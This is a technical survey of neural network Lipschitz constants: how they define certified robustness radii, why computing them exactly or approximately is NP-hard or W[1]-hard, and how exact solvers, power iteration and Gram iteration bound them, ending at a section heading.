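# Training neural networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, and estimating that constant

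## What the Lipschitz constant of a network measures

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, moving the input by one unit, from any starting point and in any direction, moves the output by at most three. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the inequality behind it to his 1864 study of Fourier series.

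A neural network that classifies images is a function from a list of pixel values to a list of scores, one for each possible class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers began to care about the Lipschitz constants of such functions because of adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, although the prediction changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced such images for every network they studied and looked for an explanation in the layers, the successive steps that make up a network. They computed an upper limit on the magnification in each learned layer of AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time. The eight limits run from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, large enough to allow an invisible change in the pixels to cause a decisive change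 in the scores. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough limit rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

### Definition, and the choice of norm

Let $f$ map lists of $n$ numbers to lists of $m$ numbers, and choose a norm (a way of measuring length) for the inputs and another for the outputs. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the constant over a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ as

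$$L(f,\mathcal{X})=\sup_{x\neq y\in\mathcal{X}}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_{\text{out}}}{\|x-y\|_{\text{in}}},$$

the smallest number that no such ratio exceeds. When $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole input space, this is the global Lipschitz constant, or simply $L$. When $\mathcal{X}$ is a smaller region, such as a ball around one image, it is a local Lipschitz constant. A local constant never exceeds the global one. It can be much smaller, because a network may be steep only in parts of the input space that no photograph comes near. The price is that someone has to compute it afresh for every image, whereas one global number serves them all.

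A function's Lipschitz constant depends heavily on the choice of norms. For example, the function that adds up the 784 pixel values of a 28 × 28 image has a constant of 28 in the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares), reached by spreading a step of length 1 evenly over all the pixels. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which records only the largest change to any single pixel, a step of length 1 can raise every pixel by 1, so the constant is 784. In the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes, it is 1. The norm can also change which of two functions has the larger constant. The pixel sum divided by 28 has a smaller constant than the function "twice the first pixel" in the Euclidean norm (1 against 2) but a much larger one in $\ell_\infty$ (28 against 2). A Lipschitz constant quoted without its norms is therefore of little use. Unless stated otherwise, the norm is Euclidean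 for both inputs and outputs.

### The constant as the largest slope

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant $L$ is the steepest slope of the graph. For a differentiable function of many variables, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives at a point. The Jacobian's operator norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a small step, and $L$ is the largest value of this norm over all inputs.

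The Lipschitz constant $L$ equals the largest Jacobian norm. Along the straight line from $x$ to $y$, each short segment changes the output by at most the largest Jacobian norm times the segment's length, and summing over the segments shows that $L$ is no larger than that norm. At a point where the Jacobian norm is at or near its largest, a tiny step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most changes the output by almost exactly that norm times the length of the step, so $L$ is no smaller either.

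For a local constant, the straight line has to stay inside the region, so the equality needs a convex region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes this condition. Jordan and Dimakis state their version for any open region, which is too broad. For example, a function equal to 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate interval has zero slope on both, but a positive Lipschitz constant over the two together. In practice the region is usually a ball or a box, and both are convex.

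Most networks in this literature are not differentiable everywhere because they use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The activation pattern at a given input specifies which units are on and which are off. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so its Jacobian is fixed. Where the pattern switches, the function has a kink and no derivative.

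The Lipschitz constant $L$ is still the supremum of the Jacobian norm when the network has kinks, where it is not differentiable. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, and take the supremum over the differentiable points. Jordan and Dimakis extend this equality to arbitrary norms and several outputs by using a generalized Jacobian at each kink, which is the set of all limits of Jacobians from nearby differentiable points and all their weighted averages. A norm is convex, so it is largest over this set at an extreme point, and the extreme points are Jacobians from the neighbouring smooth pieces. *LipBaB* (2021), a paper on exact computation, concludes from this that the non-differentiable points can be left out. For a ReLU network, $L$ is therefore the largest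 norm among finitely many matrices, one for each activation pattern that occurs on some open region of inputs.

Software can return the wrong derivative at a point where ReLU has a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at $x=0$. They also prove that almost every choice of weights avoids this kind of error.

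### Spectral norms and the composition rule

A linear layer computes $Wx+b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a vector of biases. The biases cancel in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of $W$. In the Euclidean norm, this is the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, the largest singular value of $W$. In $\ell_\infty$, it is the largest sum of absolute values along any row (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018, *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*). A convolution, which image networks use to slide a filter across their input, is also a linear map, so it has a spectral norm too. An orthogonal matrix preserves Euclidean length, so its spectral norm is 1.

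Layers follow one another, and their constants multiply. If $f$ has constant $L_f$ and $g$ has constant $L_g$, then

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\|\le L_g\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L_g L_f\,\|x-y\|.$$

Applying this through all $K$ layers of a network gives the product bound,

$$L\le \|W_K\|_2\cdots\|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2,$$

provided that the activation functions between the linear layers have constants of at most 1. ReLU and tanh both have constant 1. The proviso is easy to forget. Luo and colleagues list about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so in a network with ten GELU layers the product of the spectral norms needs an extra factor of $1.13^{10}\approx 3.4$ before it is an upper bound at all. Where branches of a network add, their constants add as well. A skip connection, which carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output, gives at most $1+L_{\text{layer}}$.

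A network built only from 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs, is therefore itself 1-Lipschitz. Much of the later work on training relies on this property.

How much the product bound gives away is visible in a network with two ReLU units:

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The slope is 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, so the exact constant is 1. The first layer is the column $(1,-1)^\top$ and the second is the row $(1,1)$. Each has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2.

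We can find the missing factor by following a step of length 1 from a positive input. The first layer turns it into $(1,-1)$, of length $\sqrt2$. ReLU keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, which leaves $(1,0)$, of length 1. The second layer magnifies by $\sqrt2$ only along the direction $(1,1)$, and it sends $(1,0)$ to 1. Each spectral norm is the most its layer can magnify any step, but here no step is magnified by the maximum in both layers. Scaman and Virmaux show that the product bound is exact only if the activations map each layer's most-stretched direction onto that of the next layer, and they expect the directions to be misaligned in practice. No choice of weights makes the bound exact for $|x|$, because Anil and colleagues prove that a ReLU network whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1 cannot compute the absolute value.

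### From margin to certified radius

The practical use of $L$ is to turn a score into a guarantee. Suppose a network gives input $x$ the scores $F_1(x),F_2(x),\dots$ and predicts class $y$. The margin $M$ is the score of $y$ minus the highest score of any other class. Now change the input by $\delta$. The list of scores moves by a Euclidean distance of at most $L\|\delta\|$. For a rival class $j$ to overtake, the gap $F_y-F_j$ has to close, and the most efficient way to close it is for $F_y$ to fall and $F_j$ to rise by the same amount, $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt2$ each. The gap then shrinks by $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no other movement of the same length shrinks it further. The prediction cannot change as long as this is less than $M$, which gives the certified radius

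$$r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and build a training method on it. Computing the certificate takes one forward pass once $L$ or an upper bound on it is known.

With $L=1$ and a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.354, or about 90/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. The radius limits the total Euclidean length of the change, so one pixel value may change by 90 steps, or all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by about 1.6 steps each. Certifying a radius of 36/255, a common choice in published comparisons, requires a margin of 0.2 when $L=1$.

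The margin alone does not determine the radius. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the margin from 0.5 to 5, but it also raises $L$ from 1 to 10, so the radius does not change.

The factor $\sqrt2$ is specific to the Euclidean norm. For a general $\ell_p$ norm, Brau and colleagues give the denominator as $2^{1/q}L$, with $1/p+1/q=1$, which is $2L$ for $\ell_\infty$. Some certificates have no such factor because they directly bound the Lipschitz constant of the difference $F_y-F_j$, which has a single output. Tsuzuku and colleagues do this in a second version of their result. For a two-class network with one score, whose sign decides the class, the radius is the absolute value of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant.

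A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog with a margin of 0.5, the formula still certifies "dog" out to the same radius of 0.354. The usual metric, certified robust accuracy (CRA), therefore counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least some chosen $\varepsilon$. The guarantee also covers only changes that are small in the stated norm. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel looks harmless but can be a large change in Euclidean distance. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, so a small radius may mean that the network is fragile or only that the bound on $L$ is loose.

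### Exact values, upper bounds and lower bounds

Published values of "the Lipschitz constant" of a network are of three kinds, and confusing them can make a guarantee false. For example, a classifier with the single score $|x|-1$ answers "far" when the score is positive and "near" when it is negative. At $x=3$ the score is 2, and the nearest point where the answer changes is $x=1$, which is 2 away.

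| Number put in place of L | Value | Radius claimed at x = 3 | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constant | 1 | 2 | Yes, and it equals the real distance |
| Upper bound (product bound) | 2 | 1 | Yes, but it is half the real distance |
| Lower bound (ratio for the pair −1 and 3) | 0.5 | 4 | No: x = 0 lies within that radius and gets the answer "near" |

Only an upper bound or the exact value supports a guarantee, but even a large upper bound does not show that a network is fragile. A lower bound shows that the network magnifies some change in its input by at least that much. It can also reveal that an upper bound is wrong, or show that a correct one is close to the exact value. The exact value would serve the purposes of both bounds, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so most work relies on bounds.

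An attack is a search, usually by gradient steps, for a small input change that alters the output as much as possible or flips the class. It yields a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ and an upper estimate of robustness. Suppose an attack on the classifier above moves the input from 3 to 0.9. The score falls from 2 to −0.1, a change of 2.1 over a distance of 2.1, so $L$ is at least 1. Because the class flips, the safe radius at $x=3$ is less than 2.1. **An attack cannot bound $L$ from above.** Even if a million attempts find no ratio greater than 5, an untested pair of inputs may have a greater one. Similarly, the true share of inputs on which a network is both correct and robust at radius $\varepsilon$ is at least its CRA and at most its accuracy under attack.

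A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples can be far too low. In an experiment in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the empirically computed constant was about a thousand times smaller than the largest local constant. Actual input changes achieved the larger value, but only within a small neighbourhood of each sample.

Tsuzuku and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure how loose their certificates were. The margin divided by an upper bound on $L$ is at most the margin divided by $L$, which is at most the margin divided by the local constant, which is at most the size of the smallest change that flips the class. They could not compute $L$ or the local constant, so they substituted the largest gradients that a search had found, and pointed out that the last inequality then no longer holds. On a network trained without regularization,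 their upper bound was 39.9 times the largest gradient found. That gradient cannot exceed $L$, so the upper bound is at most 39.9 times $L$, but the experiment cannot narrow down the ratio any further.

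## Proofs that the exact constant is expensive to compute

Since the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest Jacobian norm over the activation patterns that occur, the most direct way to compute it is to list those patterns. The Jacobian for each one is

$$J=W_K D_{K-1}W_{K-1}\cdots D_1W_1.$$

Here $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off.

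A network with $N$ units has $2^N$ conceivable patterns. Pintore and Després (2024) note in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that this often makes the calculation impossible. With 60 units there are about $10^{18}$ patterns, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 36 years.

Some conceivable patterns do not occur on any region of inputs. The network $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has four conceivable patterns, but both units are off only at $x=0$, and they are never both on because $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive. The formula for $J$ still assigns a slope to these two patterns. In this example that slope is 0, so including them does not change the largest slope.

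Changing one sign in the network makes the formula overestimate the constant, because the formula includes impossible patterns. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, so its constant is 1, but the formula gives a slope of 2 for the impossible pattern with both units on. The maximum over all conceivable patterns is an upper bound on $L$, as Pintore and Després point out, but it can be too large, so an exact method has to check which patterns are reachable.

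### Listing only the reachable patterns

With one hidden layer, each unit switches along a hyperplane in the input space, which is a line if there are two inputs. A hundred lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so a network with 100 units and two inputs can produce at most 5,051 of the $2^{100}$ conceivable activation patterns on open regions. This maximum grows as inputs are added, and with 100 or more inputs, all $2^{100}$ patterns can occur.

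Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe a way to enumerate the linear regions of deeper networks. The algorithm works one layer at a time. For each region found so far, it stores the inequalities that define the region and the linear map that the network computes there. Within a region, the units of the next layer are linear functions of the input, so they cut the region along hyperplanes. The algorithm uses a linear program to check whether each resulting piece has an interior, and discards the pieces that do not. For $d$ inputs and $K$ layers of at most $n$ units, the running time is about $n^{(K-1)d}$, times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. This is practical for two inputs and one hidden layer but infeasible for a 784-pixel image.

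### One hidden layer is enough for NP-hardness

Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that a better algorithm could avoid the enumeration. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

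The NP-hardness proof by Scaman and Virmaux covers two-layer ReLU networks (one hidden layer and a linear output layer) in the Euclidean norm. They start from the known NP-hard problem of maximizing $\sum_i (h_i^\top\sigma)^2$ over all vectors $\sigma$ with entries between 0 and 1, for given vectors $h_i$. They then build a network whose first weight matrix has the $h_i$ as its columns and whose output is the sum of the hidden units. If $\sigma$ records which units are on, the gradient is $(h_1^\top\sigma,\dots,h_n^\top\sigma)$, and its squared length is the sum to be maximized. Every on/off pattern occurs for some input because the first weight matrix has full rank. Allowing fractional entries in $\sigma$ doesn't change the maximum, because a convex function on a cube is largest at a corner. An efficient algorithm for computing $L$ would therefore solve the original problem efficiently.

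The same idea is easier to see on a graph. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, study a problem from control engineering, but the function at the centre of their first proof is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They use it to encode MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. A version with a single output has one input per edge and one unit per vertex. For a triangle it is

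$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-x_3).$$

Each edge's input enters the units of its two endpoints with opposite signs. The derivative with respect to that input is 0 if both units are on, because their contributions cancel, or if both are off. If exactly one is on, the derivative is 1 or −1. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges between vertices whose units are on and vertices whose units are off. Dividing a triangle's vertices into two groups cuts at most two of its three edges, so $L=\sqrt2$ for a triangle.

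Johan Håstad proved that even approximating the maximum cut of a graph within any factor below 17/16 is NP-hard. Since $L$ is the square root of the maximum cut, Li and colleagues conclude that approximating $L$ within any factor below $\sqrt{17/16}$, or about 1.03, is also NP-hard.

### Rough estimates are hard too

A robustness certificate could easily tolerate an error of 3%, but Jordan and Dimakis rule out efficient algorithms for even much cruder estimates. Their result covers ReLU networks with one output and with inputs measured in the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. They relate $L$ to the size of the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them, which is one of the hardest quantities to approximate. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, meaning that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time, then no polynomial-time algorithm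 approximates $L$ within a factor of order $s^{1-c}$, for any constant $c>0$, where $s$ is the size of the network's description. When $c$ is small, this factor grows almost in proportion to $s$.

For three-layer networks (two hidden layers), approximating the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is NP-hard, a result that Froese and colleagues credit to Jordan and Dimakis and to a 2025 paper. A short argument shows why the third layer matters. Let $f$ be a two-layer network without biases. Deciding whether $f$ is positive anywhere is NP-hard. Applying one more ReLU to the output gives the three-layer network $\mathrm{ReLU}(f)$. If $f$ is never positive, this network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0; otherwise the constant is greater than 0. An estimate that is correct to within any factor distinguishes these two cases.

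Multiplying the layers' spectral norms still gives a quick upper bound on $L$, and semidefinite relaxations give tighter bounds in polynomial time. But if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can produce a bound within a fixed factor of $L$ for every network.

### Networks with few inputs

Enumeration is slow because the number of inputs $d$ appears in the exponent of its running time. A network with 1,000 units in one hidden layer has on the order of $10^6$ regions if $d=2$, but up to about $10^{23}$ if $d=10$. A more useful algorithm would take time $g(d)$ times a fixed polynomial in the network's size, where $g$ may grow arbitrarily fast. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. W[1]-hard problems almost certainly have no such algorithm, since finding one for any of them would also provide one for many other problems where every attempt to find one has failed.

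Froese and colleagues prove that computing $L$ is W[1]-hard in $d$ for two-layer ReLU networks, in every $\ell_p$ norm. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to $d$, so simple enumeration is close to optimal.

Their proofs encode a large search in a network with few inputs. The search is for $k$ vertices, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them, in a graph whose vertices have $k$ colours. The network has $k$ inputs, one for each colour, and each input's value selects a vertex of that colour. Groups of three hidden units produce narrow spikes that add 1 to the output when an input equals a vertex's number. Further spikes add 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of the numbers of two vertices joined by an edge. The vertex numbers come from a Sidon set, in which all pairwise sums differ, so each sum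 identifies a single edge. The output reaches its highest conceivable value, $k+k(k-1)/2$, only if the $k$ vertices exist. Froese and colleagues modify this network to extend the result from the maximum output to the Lipschitz constant.

For a single input, depth decides whether the problem is hard. A network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and one input has at most $n+1$ linear pieces, and anyone can check them all. Deep networks can have exponentially many. The function

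$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval $[0,1]$ and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it $n$ times in a row gives a sawtooth with $2^n$ pieces, from only two units per layer.

Li and colleagues divide the interval in this way and match each of the $2^n$ subintervals to one true/false assignment of $n$ variables. They then add layers that evaluate a logical formula made of clauses with two variables each. On every subinterval the output rises and falls with a slope of $2^{n+1}$ times the number of clauses satisfied there, so $L$ is $2^{n+1}$ times the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. Another theorem of Håstad's shows that approximating that number within a factor below 22/21, about 1.05, is NP-hard. Approximating the Lipschitz constant of deep ReLU networks with one input and one output within such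 a factor is therefore NP-hard too.

### Convex networks, and the norms that make them easy

If all the weights after the first layer are non-negative, a ReLU network computes a convex function of its input. Finding the minimum of such an input-convex network takes polynomial time, which raised the hope that its Lipschitz constant would be easy to compute too. The simplest case is $f(x)=\sum_r \mathrm{ReLU}(a_r^\top x)$, for which Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, use the identity

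$$L=\max_{s\in\{0,1\}^n}\Big\|\sum_r s_r a_r\Big\|_2 .$$

This maximum is over all patterns, whether or not any input can reach them. Reachability doesn't need to be checked because $f(x)$ is the largest value of $(\sum_r s_ra_r)^\top x$ over all choices of $s$. If the longest sum has length $R$, then moving one unit from the origin in its direction raises $f$ by at least $R$. The network for $|x|$ has this form, so its impossible patterns did not change the maximum.

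The remaining task, choosing which of the vectors $a_r$ to add so that their sum is as long as possible, is still hard. Scaman and Virmaux's network already had this convex form, but with as many inputs as units. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even if each unit has at most nine non-zero weights, all integers. Restricting the inputs to the unit ball does not make the problem easier, because without biases, scaling an input down leaves its activation pattern unchanged, so every pattern occurs inside the ball. In *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) extend the hardness result to every $\ell_p$ norm with rational $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. Several groups settled the Euclidean case independently, and Das and colleagues report that an AI pipeline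 produced one of the proofs.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also show that deciding whether $L$ is at least a given number is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP itself. A "yes" therefore has a short proof: name the units to switch on, and anyone can add up their vectors and measure the result. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that would cover every "no". **Lower bounds on $L$ are thus easy to check once someone has found them, while upper bounds, which certificates need, may have no short proof.**

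Approximation is more feasible here than for three-layer networks. Fixed-parameter algorithms exist for any fixed accuracy, and known methods reach a relative error of $\varepsilon$ in time that grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that the dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ cannot be a polynomial whose degree is independent of $d$, unless all W[1] problems are fixed-parameter tractable. With few inputs, it may be feasible to compute the constant to within 10% but not to within 0.001%.

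Two norms escape the hardness altogether. Froese and colleagues show that the $\ell_1$ constant of an input-convex network takes polynomial time to compute, and that the $\ell_\infty$ constant is fixed-parameter tractable. The reasons are simple for the one-layer sum above:

- If the input norm is $\ell_1$, $L$ is the largest absolute value of any partial derivative. For each input, the extreme values come from switching on exactly the units with a positive weight on that input, or exactly those with a negative one. This takes only $2d$ sums.
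- If the input norm is $\ell_\infty$, $L$ is the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives. It equals the largest value of $f$ on the $2^d$ points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Ten inputs require 1,024 evaluations of the network, but a 784-pixel image would require $2^{784}$.

The table lists the results by type of network. "Hard in $d$" means W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

| ReLU network | Input norm | Result | Assumption | Source |
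|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Euclidean | No polynomial-time exact algorithm | P ≠ NP | Scaman and Virmaux |
| One hidden layer | Every $\ell_p$ | Exact value hard in $d$ | FPT ≠ W[1] | Froese and colleagues |
| Two hidden layers | Every $\ell_p$ | No constant-factor approximation in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Earlier work credited by Froese and colleagues |
| General, one output | $\ell_1$, $\ell_\infty$ | No approximation within order $s^{1-c}$ in polynomial time | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Jordan and Dimakis |
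| Deep, one input and one output | Absolute value | No approximation below 22/21 in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Li and colleagues |
| Convex, one hidden layer | $\ell_p$, $p$ rational, $1<p<\infty$ | Exact value hard in $d$ | FPT ≠ W[1] | Das and colleagues |
| Convex | $\ell_1$ | Polynomial-time exact algorithm | None | Froese and colleagues |
| Convex | $\ell_\infty$ | Fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ | None | Froese and colleagues |

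### Exact solvers

All the hardness results concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs have weights that encode graphs and logical formulas, and training on photographs does not necessarily produce similar weights. The theorems do not show that a particular trained network is hard to analyse, that its Lipschitz constant is large, or that an easily computed upper bound on it is loose. They also do not rule out designing layers for which such a bound is tight. Finding out how hard trained networks are to analyse in practice requires running an exact solver on them.

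Jordan and Dimakis built such a solver, LipMIP, for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. It turns the search for the largest gradient into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The region of inputs has to be bounded, so the result is a local Lipschitz constant. Each ReLU unit gets a variable $a$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's input $z$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, two linear inequalities tie $a$ to $z$:

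$$l(1-a)\le z\le u\,a .$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $z$ to be at least 0, and setting $a=0$ forces it to be at most 0. A unit whose input cannot change sign within the region needs no such variable, so the computation is easier for small regions.

The program also has to represent the backward pass, which computes the gradient. At each unit, the backward pass multiplies an incoming derivative $g$ by $a$. A product of two variables is not linear, but if $g$ lies between $l'$ and $u'$, the result $y$ can be described by

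$$l'a\le y\le u'a,\qquad g-u'(1-a)\le y\le g-l'(1-a).$$

These inequalities give $y=g$ when $a=1$ and $y=0$ when $a=0$. Earlier mixed-integer programs for checking robustness encoded only the forward pass.

The forward constraints exclude unreachable patterns, except for some that can arise when units have input 0. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, both units have input 0 at $x=0$, so the program may set both to "on" there. PyTorch makes the same kind of error at a kink, and almost every choice of weights avoids it.

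Standard solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. The solver first lets every $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on $L$. It then picks a unit and solves the problem twice, once with the unit on and once with it off, and keeps splitting this way. If the upper bound for a branch falls below a gradient norm already found elsewhere, the solver discards every pattern in that branch. Stopping early still leaves a valid upper bound. *LipBaB* applies branch and bound directly to the activation patterns and works for any $\ell_p$ norm.

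Jordan and Dimakis timed LipMIP on two kinds of small trained network in 2020:

| Network | Region of inputs | LipMIP, mean time ± standard deviation | Linear relaxation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s | $\ell_\infty$ balls of size 0.1 | 69 ± 70 seconds | 0.23 seconds, 39% too high |
| 10 inputs, hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, trained on synthetic data | Unit hypercube | 39 ± 35 seconds | 0.03 seconds, 362% too high |

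The first network has 60 hidden units, and checking every conceivable pattern for that many units would take decades. The solver took about a minute on average, so these networks were far from the worst case. However, the spread in times was as large as the mean, and 60 units is tiny for an image classifier. Jordan and Dimakis thought the method was unlikely to scale to the largest classifiers.

Researchers can still use small networks with known constants to measure the error of faster methods and to see how training changes $L$. Jordan and Dimakis found that the exact constant rose during training under every scheme they tried. Penalizing the squared size of the weights left $L$ higher than using no penalty, although it might be expected to lower it. Training on adversarial examples kept $L$ lowest. The experiment used one small network and synthetic data, so the ranking may not hold for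 image classifiers.

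## Upper bounds calculated from the weights

A certificate requires an upper bound on $L$, and the bound is useful only if it can be computed in a reasonable time and is not far above the true constant. All the methods for finding one start from the network's weights. The product bound takes the least computation because it treats each layer separately. Methods that take more computation also account for how successive layers interact.

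The product bound multiplies the spectral norms of the linear layers by the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid's constant as 1, but Luo and colleagues prove that it is 1/4. For a network with five sigmoid layers, using 1/4 instead of 1 makes the bound $4^5=1{,}024$ times smaller without extra computation.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

The usual way to find the spectral norm of a large matrix $W$ is power iteration:

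1. Draw a random vector $u$ and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute $Wu$ and scale it to length 1 to get $v$.
3. Compute $W^\top v$ and scale it to length 1 to get a new $u$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as desired, then return $\|Wu\|$.

Each round multiplies the part of $u$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction that $W$ stretches most comes to dominate. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a spectral norm of 2. If $u$ starts with two equal coordinates, the estimate is 1.581 before the first round, 1.955 after one round and 1.997 after two.

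All three estimates are too low. The spectral norm is the largest value of $\|Wu\|$ over all unit vectors $u$, so any particular $u$ gives a lower bound. **If power iteration stops early, the product of the estimates may be smaller than $L$, and then it can't support a guarantee.** For example, if the estimate for each of ten layers is 5% too low, the product is 40% too low, and every radius calculated from it is 67% larger than the product bound justifies. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close together. If the second is 99% of the first, the component along the second singular vector, relative to the first, is still 13% of its initial size after a hundred rounds.

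Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the spectral norm from above instead. They start with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the largest one, $\sigma_1$. They then replace the matrix $G$ with $G^\top G$, which squares every singular value, and repeat. Taking the appropriate root of the Frobenius norm at step $t$ gives

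$$\big(\sigma_1^{2^t}+\sigma_2^{2^t}+\dots\big)^{1/2^t}\;\ge\;\sigma_1 .$$

The largest term soon outweighs the others. For the matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the first three bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Even for a matrix with 1,000 equal singular values, ten squarings bring the bound to within 0.4% of the true value.

In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. But each Gram step takes more computation, because it multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix and a vector. The matrix entries also grow so fast that the algorithm has to rescale them at every step. It must then undo the rescaling at the end so that the result is still an upper bound.

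### The norm of a convolution

A convolution that takes a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels to another of the same size corresponds to a matrix with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. Power iteration can estimate the norm of this matrix without writing it out. For a layer $f(x)=Wx+b$, Scaman and Virmaux note that $W^\top Wx$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|^2$, which any deep-learning library can compute. The estimate is still a lower bound on the layer's norm.

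Gram iteration needs explicit matrices, but the convolution's full matrix is huge. The Fourier transform splits it into small blocks if the image wraps around at its edges (circular padding), because the convolution then acts on each spatial frequency separately and mixes only the channels. This gives 1,024 blocks, one per frequency, each of size 64 × 64. The spectral norm of the full matrix is the largest spectral norm of any block, and a graphics processor can bound all the blocks in parallel.

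Most image networks surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so the norm calculated for circular padding can be too small to be an upper bound. For example, a filter that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour, on a line of three pixels, has norm 1.732 with circular padding but 1.802 with zero padding. Calculating the circular norm for a slightly larger image gives a valid bound. This works because a zero-padded convolution is the same as adding a border of zeros, applying the circular convolution and cropping the result, and neither adding zeros nor cropping increases a vector's Euclidean norm. In the example, the circular norm on four pixels is 2, which is above the zero-padded norm of 1.802.

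Another shortcut, which Delattre and colleagues attribute to a 2018 paper by Miyato and others, is to arrange the filter's weights in a matrix with one row per output channel and use that matrix's spectral norm. For the same filter, the matrix has a single row containing 1 and −1, so its norm is 1.414. This shortcut doesn't give an upper bound either, because the filter doubles every value on a long line of pixels that alternate between 1 and −1.

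### Why the product can be far too large

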